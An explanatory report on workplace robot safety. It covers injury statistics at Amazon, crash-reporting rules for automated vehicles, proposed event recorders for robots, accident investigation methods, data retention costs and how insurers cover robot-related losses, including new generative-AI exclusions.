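### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones at Amazon

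Robots can also injure people without touching them, by changing the work that people do. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones, using annual injury records for individual warehouses. The records covered more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The study classed an injury as severe if it made the worker miss days of work, and as non-severe otherwise.

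The robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. This is probably because robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks, and the remaining workers make fewer kinds of movement at a faster pace. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), an account of the study from Greenwood's university, George Mason, gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries. The additional non-severe injuries included strains and problems from repetitive motion.

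Part of the evidence about pace comes from workers' online comments, which nobody independently verified. Some described picking targets two or three times as high as at conventional centres. Amazon also chose which warehouses to automate, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the result.

Other analyses of Amazon's injury data appear to contradict the study. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that the news organisation Reveal found injury rates 50% higher at warehouses with robots. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at non-robotic sites.

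Different definitions of a serious injury probably explain much of the conflict. The coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker has to move to lighter duties, even if she misses no work, whereas Burtch and colleagues would count that injury as non-severe. Suppose a conventional site has two lost-time injuries and three injuries that lead to lighter duties for every 100 workers. Applying the study's percentages gives a robotic site 1.2 lost-time injuries and 5.3 that lead to lighter duties. Lost-time injuries are 40% lower, but serious injuries by the coalition's definition, which includes both kinds, are 30% higher.

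The same injury can also be classed differently depending on how a manager responds. If the manager finds a seated job for someone with a sprained wrist, the injury counts as non-severe instead of severe. Amazon similarly argued that the recuperation time it grants had inflated Reveal's figures.

In October 2026, IBTimes UK reported Amazon's reply to renewed scrutiny of the study. The company said its global recordable injury rate had fallen by 43% between 2019 and 2025, and its lost-time injury rate by 70%. These figures cover all of Amazon's operations, so they don't show how robotic sites compare with conventional ones. They also mostly cover later years than the study did.

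Many of Amazon's mobile robots work in areas closed to staff and bring shelves to people at fixed stations. If a picker at one of these stations strains her shoulder, the robot's event data will show no collision or emergency stop. The fleet software may still hold useful evidence, because it controls how quickly shelves arrive. An inspector could compare the delivery rate at each station with the strain injuries there, but OSHA's injury forms don't include that rate.

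### What carmakers have to report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects much more technical detail about automated vehicles on public roads. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named makers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and driver assistance that steers and brakes while a person supervises.

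Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user is struck. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and less serious crashes with property damage go into monthly reports. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

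| | OSHA severe injury report | NHTSA crash report |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The employer | Named makers and operators |
| Deadline | 8 or 24 hours | Five days, or the middle of the next month |
| Was the automation engaged? | No such field | Required |
| Automation version | No such field | Required, but the company can ask to keep it confidential |
| Was the machine within its intended operating conditions? | No such field | Required, with the same option |
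| Near misses | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Hours or miles run | Not required | Not required |

The 30-second window would suit robots well. If an AMR hands control to a remote operator two seconds before a collision, a form that recorded only the mode at impact would list the robot as remotely operated. The order also covers a vehicle that contributes to a crash without touching anything. The warehouse equivalent would be an AMR that stops abruptly and makes a forklift driver swerve into a rack.

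NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, so nobody can turn the crash counts into rates. This is the order's main weakness, and OSHA's reports share it. Companies with better data collection may also report more crashes because they know about more of them.

The third amendment relaxed the order in June 2025. Before that, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet that deadline, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin.

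The order runs for three years from April 2025. Its paperwork needs separate approval, and in May 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation asked the White House budget office to reinstate that approval for three years. Consumer Reports (2026) supported mandatory reporting in its comments to NHTSA. IIHS (2026), a road safety institute funded by insurers, called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

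### Should workplace robots have a similar duty?

The best argument for one is that separate employers can't see a pattern that only appears across sites. If the same software release causes one injury at each of six employers' warehouses, each employer sees a single accident, and OSHA receives at most six short descriptions that may not name the robot. Before 2021, NHTSA had a comparable problem because its reports didn't identify vehicles with automation.

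NHTSA's figures suggest that the reporting workload would be manageable. The agency estimates that its current order takes 19,208 hours a year across all the companies it covers, or about ten full-time jobs. Public comments to NHTSA suggested that smaller companies need less time per report, which fits the agency's belief that they run closely monitored fleets. Most warehouse robots also run in such fleets, although a company with ten robots might never have filed a technical report before.

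Legal authority is a harder problem. NHTSA could use its existing power over vehicle makers, but OSHA regulates employers, so a duty on robot makers would probably need new legislation. OSHA could more easily add fields to employers' forms, but employers may not know which software version a robot was running unless the maker tells them.

Confidentiality could also make the reports less useful. NHTSA lets companies claim three fields as confidential: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the written account. Another warehouse with the same robot would most want to read those fields. A regulator could still use them to find patterns, so a partly confidential report would be better than none.

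Near misses are the most difficult part of reporting. They can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, and a duty limited to crashes can miss serious problems. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. If a vehicle blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, the order requires no report.

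Robots produce far too many possible near misses to report one by one. A fleet of 40 AMRs that runs 16 hours a day, with two protective stops per 100 robot-hours, makes almost 400 stops a month. Many of these are harmless, such as a stop for a pallet. Requiring a report for every stop would also give sites a reason to shrink their protective fields, because smaller fields trigger fewer stops.

A workable compromise would be to report severe injuries and protective stops separately. The employer would still notify OSHA of a severe injury within 24 hours, then send the software version, operating mode and safety configuration within about five days. That deadline would also force someone to save the data promptly. For protective stops, the employer would send only a monthly total, the number of robot-hours and any change to the protective fields. If stops fell by half in the month that someone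 shrank the fields, an inspector would have reason to visit the site.

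## Can the record show how an accident happened?

An inspector can learn from an injury report that a robot hurt someone, but needs data from the robot itself to find out how. Whether that data exists depends on decisions made long before the accident about what the robot should record, how often, and for how long.

### The ethical black box

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed a similar device for robots that would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. They called it "ethical" because they thought it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield says the law should require the device.

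*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a free draft standard for a robot data recorder. The recorder stores the names of the robot, its maker and a responsible person, followed by time-stamped records of the robot's operation.

| Data | Example in the draft | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Motors, as commanded and as measured | Left wheel angle | Every 2 seconds |
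| Short-range sensors | Infrared distance reading | Every 2 seconds |
| Camera | Still image | Every 10 seconds |
| Commands from people | "Halt" | When they occur |
| The robot's decision, with an optional reason | "Obstacle detected" | None given |

The size of the memory determines how many records the recorder can hold. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest record, so it always holds the most recent period. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, which keeps the recorder from affecting how the robot behaves.

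The draft requires only housekeeping fields in an operating record, such as the time and a checksum. Every other field is optional, including the decision. A maker could follow the format and still store almost nothing an investigator could use. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can compute a new one.

The default rates suit a slow robot in a living room better than one in a warehouse aisle. The hypothetical AMR in aisle 12 came to a stop 1.2 seconds after detecting the worker. At one record every 2 seconds, the whole event could fall between two entries. At its normal speed of 1.4 m/s, the robot would travel 2.8 m between records.

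Investigators also need to be able to trust the timestamps. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command is timestamped about 11 seconds earlier than the entry before it. This is almost certainly a copying error, but in a real log an investigator would have to work out whether a person restarted the robot before or after the surrounding entries.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, compare the device with the recorders in aircraft and cars.

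| Recorder | Main content | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight data recorder | Flight controls, sensors and autopilot settings, with more than 1,000 values on modern aircraft | 17 to 25 hours |
| Car event data recorder | The moments around a crash | As little as 30 seconds |
| Ethical black box | Sensors, motors and the robot's own decisions | Whatever the memory can hold |

Aircraft and car recorders sit in rugged units built to survive an accident. The draft standard covers only the software, not the hardware. The lack of hardware requirements matters less for a warehouse robot, which is rarely destroyed in an accident. A technician can do more damage to the data by restarting the robot than the accident does.

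### A staged accident in a warehouse

Winfield's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. The most relevant exercise, in February 2024, involved an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps its wearer lift. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

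Volunteers acted out the accident in a laboratory fitted with shelves and boxes. Only the man wearing the exoskeleton, "Paul", knew the whole story in advance. The two investigators, one of them a leading expert on accident investigation, arrived afterwards and knew only what type of robot was involved.

Paul was wearing an exoskeleton and lifting boxes on to high shelves while a colleague, "Mike", supervised. They argued and scuffled, and Mike fell and hurt his back. Mike accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denied. Paul ignored advice to take a break and went back to work alone. The organisers disconnected the exoskeleton's power, a box supposedly fell on Paul's face, and a supervisor found him on the floor.

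The recorder captured 12 values once a second. Six were for the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A minor, unplanned fault kept the muscle-sensor readings from reaching the recorder.

The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed the people involved and then read the data. They soon realised that they had two accidents to explain.

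| | What the data contained | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mike's fall | No arm movement at the time of the scuffle, and no muscle-sensor data | Paul might not have pushed him (low confidence) |
| Paul's fall | Every value dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power (high confidence) |

The data on the scuffle would have been weak even without the sensor fault, because a shove can take less than a second and the recorder could have missed it.

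The zeros were also less conclusive than they looked. Winfield and colleagues call them "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but also report that the investigators recognised in the debriefing that a recorder fault could produce the same zeros. The muscle-sensor readings had already gone missing that day. Other evidence supported the investigators' conclusion, since Paul remembered the suit resisting his movements and the paramedic could not bend its arm. The proposed remedy is a heartbeat, a regular entry that confirms the robot has power and is working.

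The investigators drew other lessons from the exercise:

- They struggled to interpret the data and had no exoskeleton expert on the team. They wanted software that could plot trends or play the data back as an animation.
- They wished they had read the data before the interviews, so that they could have asked more specific questions.
- They also saw a risk in starting with the data, because a log can be persuasive and yet cover only part of the story.

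The last two points conflict. Investigators could manage this by taking a short first statement from each witness, reading the data, and then interviewing the witnesses again.

The exercise doesn't show how much the data improved the result, because no second team investigated the same accident without the recorder. Paul and the paramedic might have led a good investigator to the power failure anyway. The project's other exercises have the same weakness. In one, volunteers investigated a care robot that failed to raise the alarm after its owner fell. In another, a software virus had changed how a child's robot dog behaved. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators reached the right answer in both.

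### What people have built since

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) mentions working recorders for two small research robots, the e-puck and the MiRo. Winfield had started writing a reusable software module in early 2021, according to Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2 the ethical black box* (2021). In the 2022 draft, he called the standard incomplete because it covers only the data and its format, and he promised further versions. The exoskeleton paper still cited that draft two years later.

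*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes another recorder, built for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals, which is closer to warehouse work. The recorder uses a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and was designed to run on a separate power supply. It receives the robot's internal messages, converts them to one format and timestamps them. Each robot was meant to copy its data to a central server whenever it returned to charge.

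To save space, the design by Mitrevski and colleagues can ignore insignificant changes in a signal. As with the exoskeleton's zeros, an unchanging distance reading could then mean that nothing moved or that the sensor had frozen. A separate monitor checks whether the laser scanners are still sending messages, and an investigator would need its data as well as the recorded signal.

All of these are research prototypes. The team has presented the proposed standard to a parliamentary group in the UK, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The closest legal requirement is in the EU Machinery Regulation, which from 2027 will require some logs but not a standard recorder or format.

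### The AGV accident of 24 May 2019

The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reproduces OSHA's summary of an accident involving an AGV made by Messersi. An employee was putting labels on pallets in an area that the AGV's software had previously excluded, but someone had changed that area's setting to "free". The AGV therefore placed a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet, dislocating and fracturing her hip. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop on the back of the vehicle, but it "failed".

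The summary gives a clear sequence of events but leaves out most of what a safety engineer would need to prevent the next accident. Filling each gap requires a different record.

| Question | Record that could answer it | What might remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the area "free", and when? | Change log of the fleet software, with the user's account | Who was using a shared login, and who asked for the change |
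| Which zones was the AGV using at 1:15 p.m.? | Version of the zone map loaded on the vehicle | Whether the clocks agreed |
| Why did it take the pallet there? | The transport order and its destination | Whether a person or the software chose the spot |
| Did it detect the employee? | Scanner output, active protective field and any muting | Whether a pallet hid her from the scanner |
| Did the emergency stop register? | Input log of the safety controller | How firmly the coworker pressed |
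| Did the motors respond? | Commanded and measured wheel speed, and the state of the brakes | Whether an earlier stop would have prevented the injury |

The word "failed" could cover several very different faults. An engineer could separate them by comparing three signals.

| Stop signal | Drive power | Wheel speed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays on | Unchanged | The coworker missed the button, or the button or its wiring was faulty |
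| Received | Stays on | Unchanged | The controller or the relays failed |
| Received | Goes off | Falls slowly | The brakes were too weak for the load |
| Received | Goes off | Falls quickly | The stop worked, but too late |
| Received | Already off | Already zero | The AGV had finished moving, and stopping it could not release her |

In the last two cases, the coworker could honestly report that the button had failed even though every part worked. Replacing the button would make no difference, and the site would instead need a way to release a trapped person.

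A site needs detailed data for a short period and a much simpler history for a long one. The emergency stop lasted seconds, so the engineer needs many readings a second. The zone change may have happened days earlier, and a recorder that keeps only 30 seconds of data, like some in cars, would have lost it.

Once the facts are established, the investigator has to decide which of them caused the injury. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues recommended why-because analysis for this. For each pair of events, the investigator asks whether the later one would still have happened without the earlier one. If the area had stayed excluded, the AGV would not have placed a pallet there, so the zone change was a cause. The investigator needs the wheel-speed data to decide whether the emergency stop was also a cause. If the AGV had already pinned her when the coworker reached the button, a perfect stop would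 not have prevented the fracture.

The method also includes things that should have happened but didn't. For this accident, they might include a risk review of the new zone and a warning to the people working there. The robot's log would have no entry for either. In the fictional care-robot case that Winfield and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the log did not record the owner's fall, but it did record that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors, which helped explain why the robot had not raised the alarm.

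### Accidents that look normal in the log

If the emergency stop registered, the AGV's log would at least have included one unusual event. In other accidents, every entry could look routine.

The robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon centre in New Jersey in 2018 was probably working as its designers intended. The source for this is an opinion piece in EHS Today that cites no official finding, so the claim needs some caution. The article also doesn't explain exactly how the robot punctured the can. A gripper that squeezed too hard might have left a spike in its force readings, whereas a heavy cart that drove over a fallen can might have left no noticeable trace.

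The useful evidence was probably in other records. The inventory system could show that the site stocked pressurised cans of an irritant and where they should have been. Packing and maintenance records might show how the can ended up within the robot's reach. Ventilation data and evacuation times could help explain why so many people needed treatment.

One of the cases NIOSH investigated raises a similar problem. In 2015, a worker at a water bottling company died in an accident with a laser-guided forklift. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that the forklift stops when its sensors detect an obstruction and restarts automatically once someone removes it, unless that person has also pressed the emergency stop. Investigators believe the worker tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without pressing the emergency stop.

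A log of that event could contain "obstruction detected", "obstruction cleared" and "motion resumed", the same entries it would contain after any harmless stop. The strongest evidence would be the lack of an emergency stop entry, because nobody pressed the button. To notice that it was missing, the investigator has to know the manufacturer's procedure as well as the log format.

### How much data to keep

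Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots that each run 16 hours a day, every day. The cameras and laser scanners on each robot produce 20 megabits (2.5 megabytes) of raw data a second. Each robot runs for about 21 million seconds a year, so it would produce about 53 terabytes, and the fleet about 10.5 petabytes.

A state log is far smaller. A robot can record the time and its position, speed, operating mode and active protective field in 100 bytes. At ten records a second, the log grows by 1 kilobyte a second, or 4.2 terabytes a year for the whole fleet.

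| What the site keeps | Per robot per day | 200 robots for a year |
|---|---|---|
| All raw sensor data | 144 GB | 10.5 PB |
| One 307 KB camera image every 10 seconds, as in the draft standard's example | 1.8 GB | 129 TB |
| State log | 58 MB | 4.2 TB |
| Raw data for 40 seconds around each protective stop | 32 MB on average | 2.3 TB |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a year of raw data would cost about $210,000 a month, and keeping a year of state logs would cost $84 a month. Few sites would pay $210,000 a month to keep raw data for investigating a handful of accidents.

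The last row of the table describes a triggered buffer. The robot constantly writes raw data to a small memory that holds the last 30 seconds. When a trigger occurs, such as a protective stop or a hard knock, the robot saves those 30 seconds and the next 10. At two protective stops per 100 robot-hours, the fleet would save about 23,000 events a year, at 100 megabytes each. With the state log, the total is 6.5 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the raw data.

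A triggered buffer saves data only if the robot detects the event. In Negri's scenario of a worker stepping into a blind spot, no protective stop occurs. If the robot only brushes against the worker, the contact may be too light to trigger a save, and the buffer overwrites the evidence 30 seconds later. Accidents in which the robot's perception failed most completely are therefore the most likely to leave no raw data.

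One robot's buffer also leaves out what other robots recorded. In the same scenario, a second robot blocked the first one's laser. The second robot's recording could show where the worker was, but nothing triggered the robot to save it. A site could reduce this problem by having the fleet software make every robot within, say, 20 m save its buffer too.

The 30-second buffer will miss causes that arose earlier, such as brake wear or a zone edited that morning, although the state log or change log may contain them. Saved events also give a distorted picture of normal operation. If a detector's confidence was low in every saved clip, an investigator can't tell whether it was equally low on days when nothing happened.

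A longer buffer on the robot would solve part of this. The 10.5 petabytes is for keeping everything for a year, but a week of raw data from one robot is only about 1 terabyte, which fits on a single drive. The data would still be there if a worker reported a sore ankle the next morning. Someone would have to copy it within the week, and the robot would have to keep the buffer through a restart, whereas SICK's scanner loses its event memory when it restarts.

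### What a neural network's log leaves out

Suppose an AMR with a learned person detector hits a worker. The log contains the camera image, the detector's score of 0.31 for "person", and the threshold of 0.50 above which the robot would have slowed down. The investigator can see that the score was too low to make the robot slow down.

An engineer still can't tell from the log why the score was 0.31. In conventional software, an engineer can follow the code to the rule that produced a decision, such as "ignore objects shorter than 10 cm". A neural network has no such rule, only trained values, none of which stands for "yellow vest" or "kneeling". Recording them all would let an engineer repeat the calculation, but that wouldn't explain the score in a way that helps anyone fix the fault.

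The usefulness of the reason field in the draft standard depends on how the robot makes decisions. If the robot follows written rules, an entry such as "obstacle detected" can identify the rule that applied, but if it uses a neural network, the same entry may only restate the output. A longer explanation written by another program may be plausible but wrong, so investigators should treat it as a claim to test.

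An engineer can test it by replay, feeding the saved image into the same version of the network and checking that the score is again 0.31. If it is, the engineer can change one thing at a time and run the network again. The figures below are invented.

| Image | Score for "person" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| Brighter lighting | 0.35 |
| Worker standing instead of kneeling | 0.44 |
| Orange vest instead of yellow | 0.88 |

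The engineer could reasonably conclude that the vest colour mattered most in this case, and test other images of people in yellow vests to see whether the problem is general. The maker could also run the image through the previous version of the network. If that version scored 0.79, the last update probably introduced the fault. These tests provide much better evidence than the original log, but they show which inputs changed the result, not how the network arrived at it. Editing an image may also make it unnatural and lower the score for reasons unrelated to the accident.

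Replay requires the images and the exact network file and settings, which the maker has to keep because a later version may give a different score. If the detector combines several images, the engineer needs the earlier ones too. Heavy compression can change a score, so an image that looks fine to a person may not reproduce the result. A state log of 1 kilobyte a second cannot be used for replay because it contains no images.

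The log needs to include the time each image arrived and the time the detector finished with it, because timing is easily lost. On a crowded site, like the one in another of Negri's scenarios, the detector may respond much later than usual. If an engineer replays the images on an idle office computer, the detector may find the worker every time, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the software was not at fault.

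Replay is much less reliable for working out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Suppose a corrected detector makes the robot brake half a second earlier. The next recorded image was taken from a position the robot would no longer have been in, so the engineer has to simulate the rest of the event and guess how quickly the wheels would have gripped the floor and whether the worker would have stepped back.

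## What do insurers ask for before they cover robots and when they pay?

An insurer needs an investigator's explanation of an accident to decide which policy pays, how much, and whether someone else should reimburse the insurer.

### Which policy pays

A US warehouse that buys robots already has most of the policies that would apply to an accident, and the robots' maker and software supplier have their own. The table simplifies the kinds of cover described in guides from an insurer, The Hartford (*The Rise and Risks of Autonomous Robots in the Workplace*), and a broker, IMA (*Emerging Liability Exposures in Advanced Manufacturing*, 2026).

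| Harm | Cover that would normally respond | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures an employee | Workers' compensation | The employer |
| A robot injures a visitor | General liability | The warehouse |
| A defective robot injures someone at a customer's site | Product liability | The maker or integrator |
| A robot starts a fire | Property, often with cover for lost income | The warehouse |
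| A hacker disables the fleet | Cyber | The warehouse |
| A software error stops a customer's production | Technology errors and omissions | The software supplier |

A robot owner can have both property and cyber insurance and still not be covered for some losses. Andrew Hill of the broker WTW gives the example of a cyberattack that makes a robot damage property (Garlick, in *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*). The property policy may exclude cyberattacks, while the cyber policy excludes property damage. The wording varies between insurers, though. FM Global, a property insurer, said its policy would pay for such damage (Business Insurance, *Robotics exposures reboot risk*).

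An accident can be very expensive without injuring anyone. The International Code Council, which publishes building codes, describes a warehouse fire that began when three grocery-picking robots collided. No one was hurt, so an injury report would not have covered the fire, but the company lost tens of millions in revenue. For automated storage systems, *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2025), from the insurer If, recommends powerful sprinklers and a plan for the fire brigade, so a property underwriter may care more about the building than about the robots' logs.

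### Why a compensation insurer may pursue the maker

Workers' compensation in the United States pays for an injured employee's medical care and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, employees generally cannot sue their employer. They can still sue the robot's maker or integrator, and the insurer that paid the compensation can usually claim its money back from whatever they recover. In many states, the insurer can also bring the claim itself. Lawyers call this subrogation, and the rules differ between states.

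A lawsuit over a robot accident can have many possible defendants. IMA mentions a case in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in which a robot killed a worker and the worker's spouse sued five companies involved in making the robot.

Event data matters to insurers because compensation doesn't depend on fault, while a claim against the maker usually depends on a defect. The Hartford tells its customers that after an accident the insurer will consider whether the maker's design was the cause or whether the company using the robot set its limits incorrectly. Its example is a robot designed for 2 to 3 mph that a user forces to 4 or 5 mph. If the log shows 2.5 mph and a protective field that matches the maker's instructions, the insurer may have a case against the maker. If it shows 5 mph, the insurer will probably bear the cost itself.

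Event data from a robot can help an insurer decide whether to sue the maker. As an invented example, suppose an insurer has paid $150,000 to an injured picker, and suing would cost $60,000. Without event data, the insurer's lawyers estimate a 30% chance of recovering the full amount. The expected recovery is $45,000, less than the cost of suing, so they drop the case. If the data raises the chance to 70%, the expected recovery is $105,000 and the case is worth bringing. Data showing the maker was not at fault also helps, because it saves the insurer from spending $60,000 on a case it would lose.

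The maker often holds the most detailed data but has little reason to give it to an insurer that is about to sue, unless a court orders disclosure.

Operation records can also hurt the insurer. A US workers' compensation policy normally includes employer's liability cover, which applies to the lawsuits that compensation law still allows against employers. IMA warns that this exposure grows when the employer failed to act on known system warnings. In some states, a robot maker facing a lawsuit can also demand a contribution from the employer. A record of repeated emergency stops at the same blind corner, which OSHA could use as evidence, could also weaken the insurer's case against the maker and lead to a second claim under the insurer's own policy.

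### What underwriters ask, and what claims staff ask

Underwriters, who set the terms of cover, and claims staff, who deal with accidents afterwards, may read the same documents for different reasons.

| Evidence | What the underwriter learns | What claims staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Whether the design met a standard | Whether this robot was still in the certified state |
| Site assessment | Which hazards the company considered | Whether it had foreseen this one |
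| Loss history | How often claims occurred | Little, unless an earlier accident was similar |
| Exposure | How much activity the premium should cover | Little |
| Change control | Whether anyone reviews updates | Who changed the robot before the accident |
| Event data | Little, unless someone totals it across the fleet | What the robot did |

Insurers' application forms are the most direct evidence of what underwriters want. On Admiral Insurance's *Product Liability Application* (2018), a form for machinery makers, applicants state whether they have written testing procedures, comply with the relevant standards, keep records of design changes and give each unit its own identification number. They also state what percentage of their products an independent facility tests and how long they keep test records. The form requires five years of claims history. It measures exposure by annual sales,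 so two makers with equal sales have the same measured exposure even if one's robots work among people all day and the other's work behind fences. It has no questions about software versions or operation records.

On a newer form, *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, applicants report whether a malfunction, software failure, lost connection or degraded sensor could injure someone, and whether anyone can access the robots remotely. Almost every AMR maker would have to answer yes to the injury question, so that answer alone gives the underwriter little information. Applicants also report payroll and headcount. US workers' compensation premiums are usually based on payroll, so if a warehouse replaces half its pickers with robots, its premium falls even if the remaining pickers spend more of the day near moving machines.

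An insurer can revisit application answers when it handles a claim. Admiral's applicants must disclose any incident, condition or suspected defect that may lead to a claim, and they sign a declaration that the insurer will rely on their answers. A maker whose logs show repeated near misses with the same cause would have trouble explaining why it left them out of its application.

IMA reports that underwriters now also want to know who controls the training data, how often someone reviews the models and what happens when a system's output conflicts with a person's judgment. It recommends change logs for models and a written reason for each override. Among the insurance sources, this comes closest to a request for a governance record, but IMA is a broker giving advice and names no insurer that requires one. IMA also claims that companies without clear answers get tighter terms and less cover,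 but its source is a Stanford article about algorithms in health insurance, not robots.

Other evidence that insurers require detailed operation records is just as weak. Mondaq's article on humanoids in supply chains says that insurers will care who approves changes to a robot's tasks and how the company documents incidents, but it quotes no insurers. Much of the remaining writing comes from companies that sell record-keeping tools. Insurers already seem to require certificates, loss history and some measure of business size. Underwriters may welcome detailed operation records, and vendors expect them to demand these records. This interpretation is based on very few published forms.

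### The generative-AI exclusions

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to attach three standard exclusions for generative AI to their liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, wrote the exclusions. It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes safety standards. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording and describes the forms as optional tools for underwriters.

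| Form | Cover it changes | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 48 would not affect a claim for a broken leg, but the other two forms might, depending on whether the robot's software fits their definition of generative AI. All three forms define it as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". The definition gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples but is not limited to them.

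| Robot | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| AMR with a laser scanner and a hand-written route planner | No, because nothing in it learned from data |
| AMR with a trained person detector | Unclear. It outputs a score, which an insurer could call a "response" |
| Humanoid steered by a model that generates movements from camera images and spoken instructions | Probably |
| Conventional arm running a program that an engineer wrote with an AI assistant | Possibly, because code is on the list |

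*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big I, distinguishes ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates content. The person detector would stay covered under that distinction. But the form doesn't exempt systems that make decisions from the exclusion, and its word "responses" is broad enough that coverage could be disputed. In US law the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

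The injury must also "arise out of" the generative AI. Suppose a generative model steers a humanoid towards a worker, and a worn brake then stops it too late. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the model's choice of route, and the warehouse that it arose out of the brake. A record of which software was in control would help to settle this, so a company that logs every decision of a generative model may be collecting the evidence its insurer needs to refuse a claim.

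These forms do not change workers' compensation, which is a separate policy, so an injured employee should still receive benefits. But the exclusions could make it harder for the compensation insurer to recover its money from the robot's maker. If the maker's product liability policy includes CG 35 08 and the exclusion applies, the maker has to cover any payment from its own funds, and a young robot company may not have enough.

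Policyholder Pulse quotes another exclusion, from Hamilton Insurance Group, that applies to systems responding to user prompts, such as ChatGPT. It would be much easier to argue that this exclusion doesn't apply to a robot that steers from its cameras without instructions. Berkley's exclusion is broader. As quoted by Jones Day (2026), a law firm, it includes any system that infers from its input how to generate "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", which describes most AMRs. Berkley wrote it for directors' and officers' liability and for errors and omissions policies, so it could affect an integrator whose software advice proves wrong, but not a warehouse's general liability cover.

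Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not have a number when Insurance Journal asked him in July (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In the same article, the lawyer Alana McMullin said that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them, but that no major court case had yet tested AI exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, says that CG 40 47 is starting to appear on policies. Stronger claims tend to come from companies with something to sell. A safety-software company's press release, carried by ACCESS Newswire (2026), says that several major insurers have moved to attach the exclusions, but does not name any. Big I quotes a co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for the resulting gap, predicting that 95% of insurers would use the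 exclusions immediately.

### Specialist robot policies

Chinese insurers have been quick to sell policies specifically for robots. China Pacific Insurance's "Ji Zhi Bao" policy, launched in 2025, covers damage to a robot and liability to third parties from testing through deployment, according to Garlick. The state-owned insurer PICC also covers system crashes caused by cyberattacks and faults in algorithms (TMTPost's *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots*).

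A university business incubator in Hubei province insured two 60 kg humanoids for a year at about 5,000 yuan each, with a maximum payout of 500,000 yuan (eHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025)). If that maximum covers both robots together, the combined premium is 2% of the maximum payout, and the insurer would break even, before expenses, if it made one full payout every 50 years. Humanoids have almost no claims history, so the insurer is very unlikely to have calculated this rate from past claims.

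In Hong Kong, Zurich (2026) announced cover that comes with the robots a customer gets from the technology company YAS. It pays for repairs and for the deductibles on the customer's other policies.

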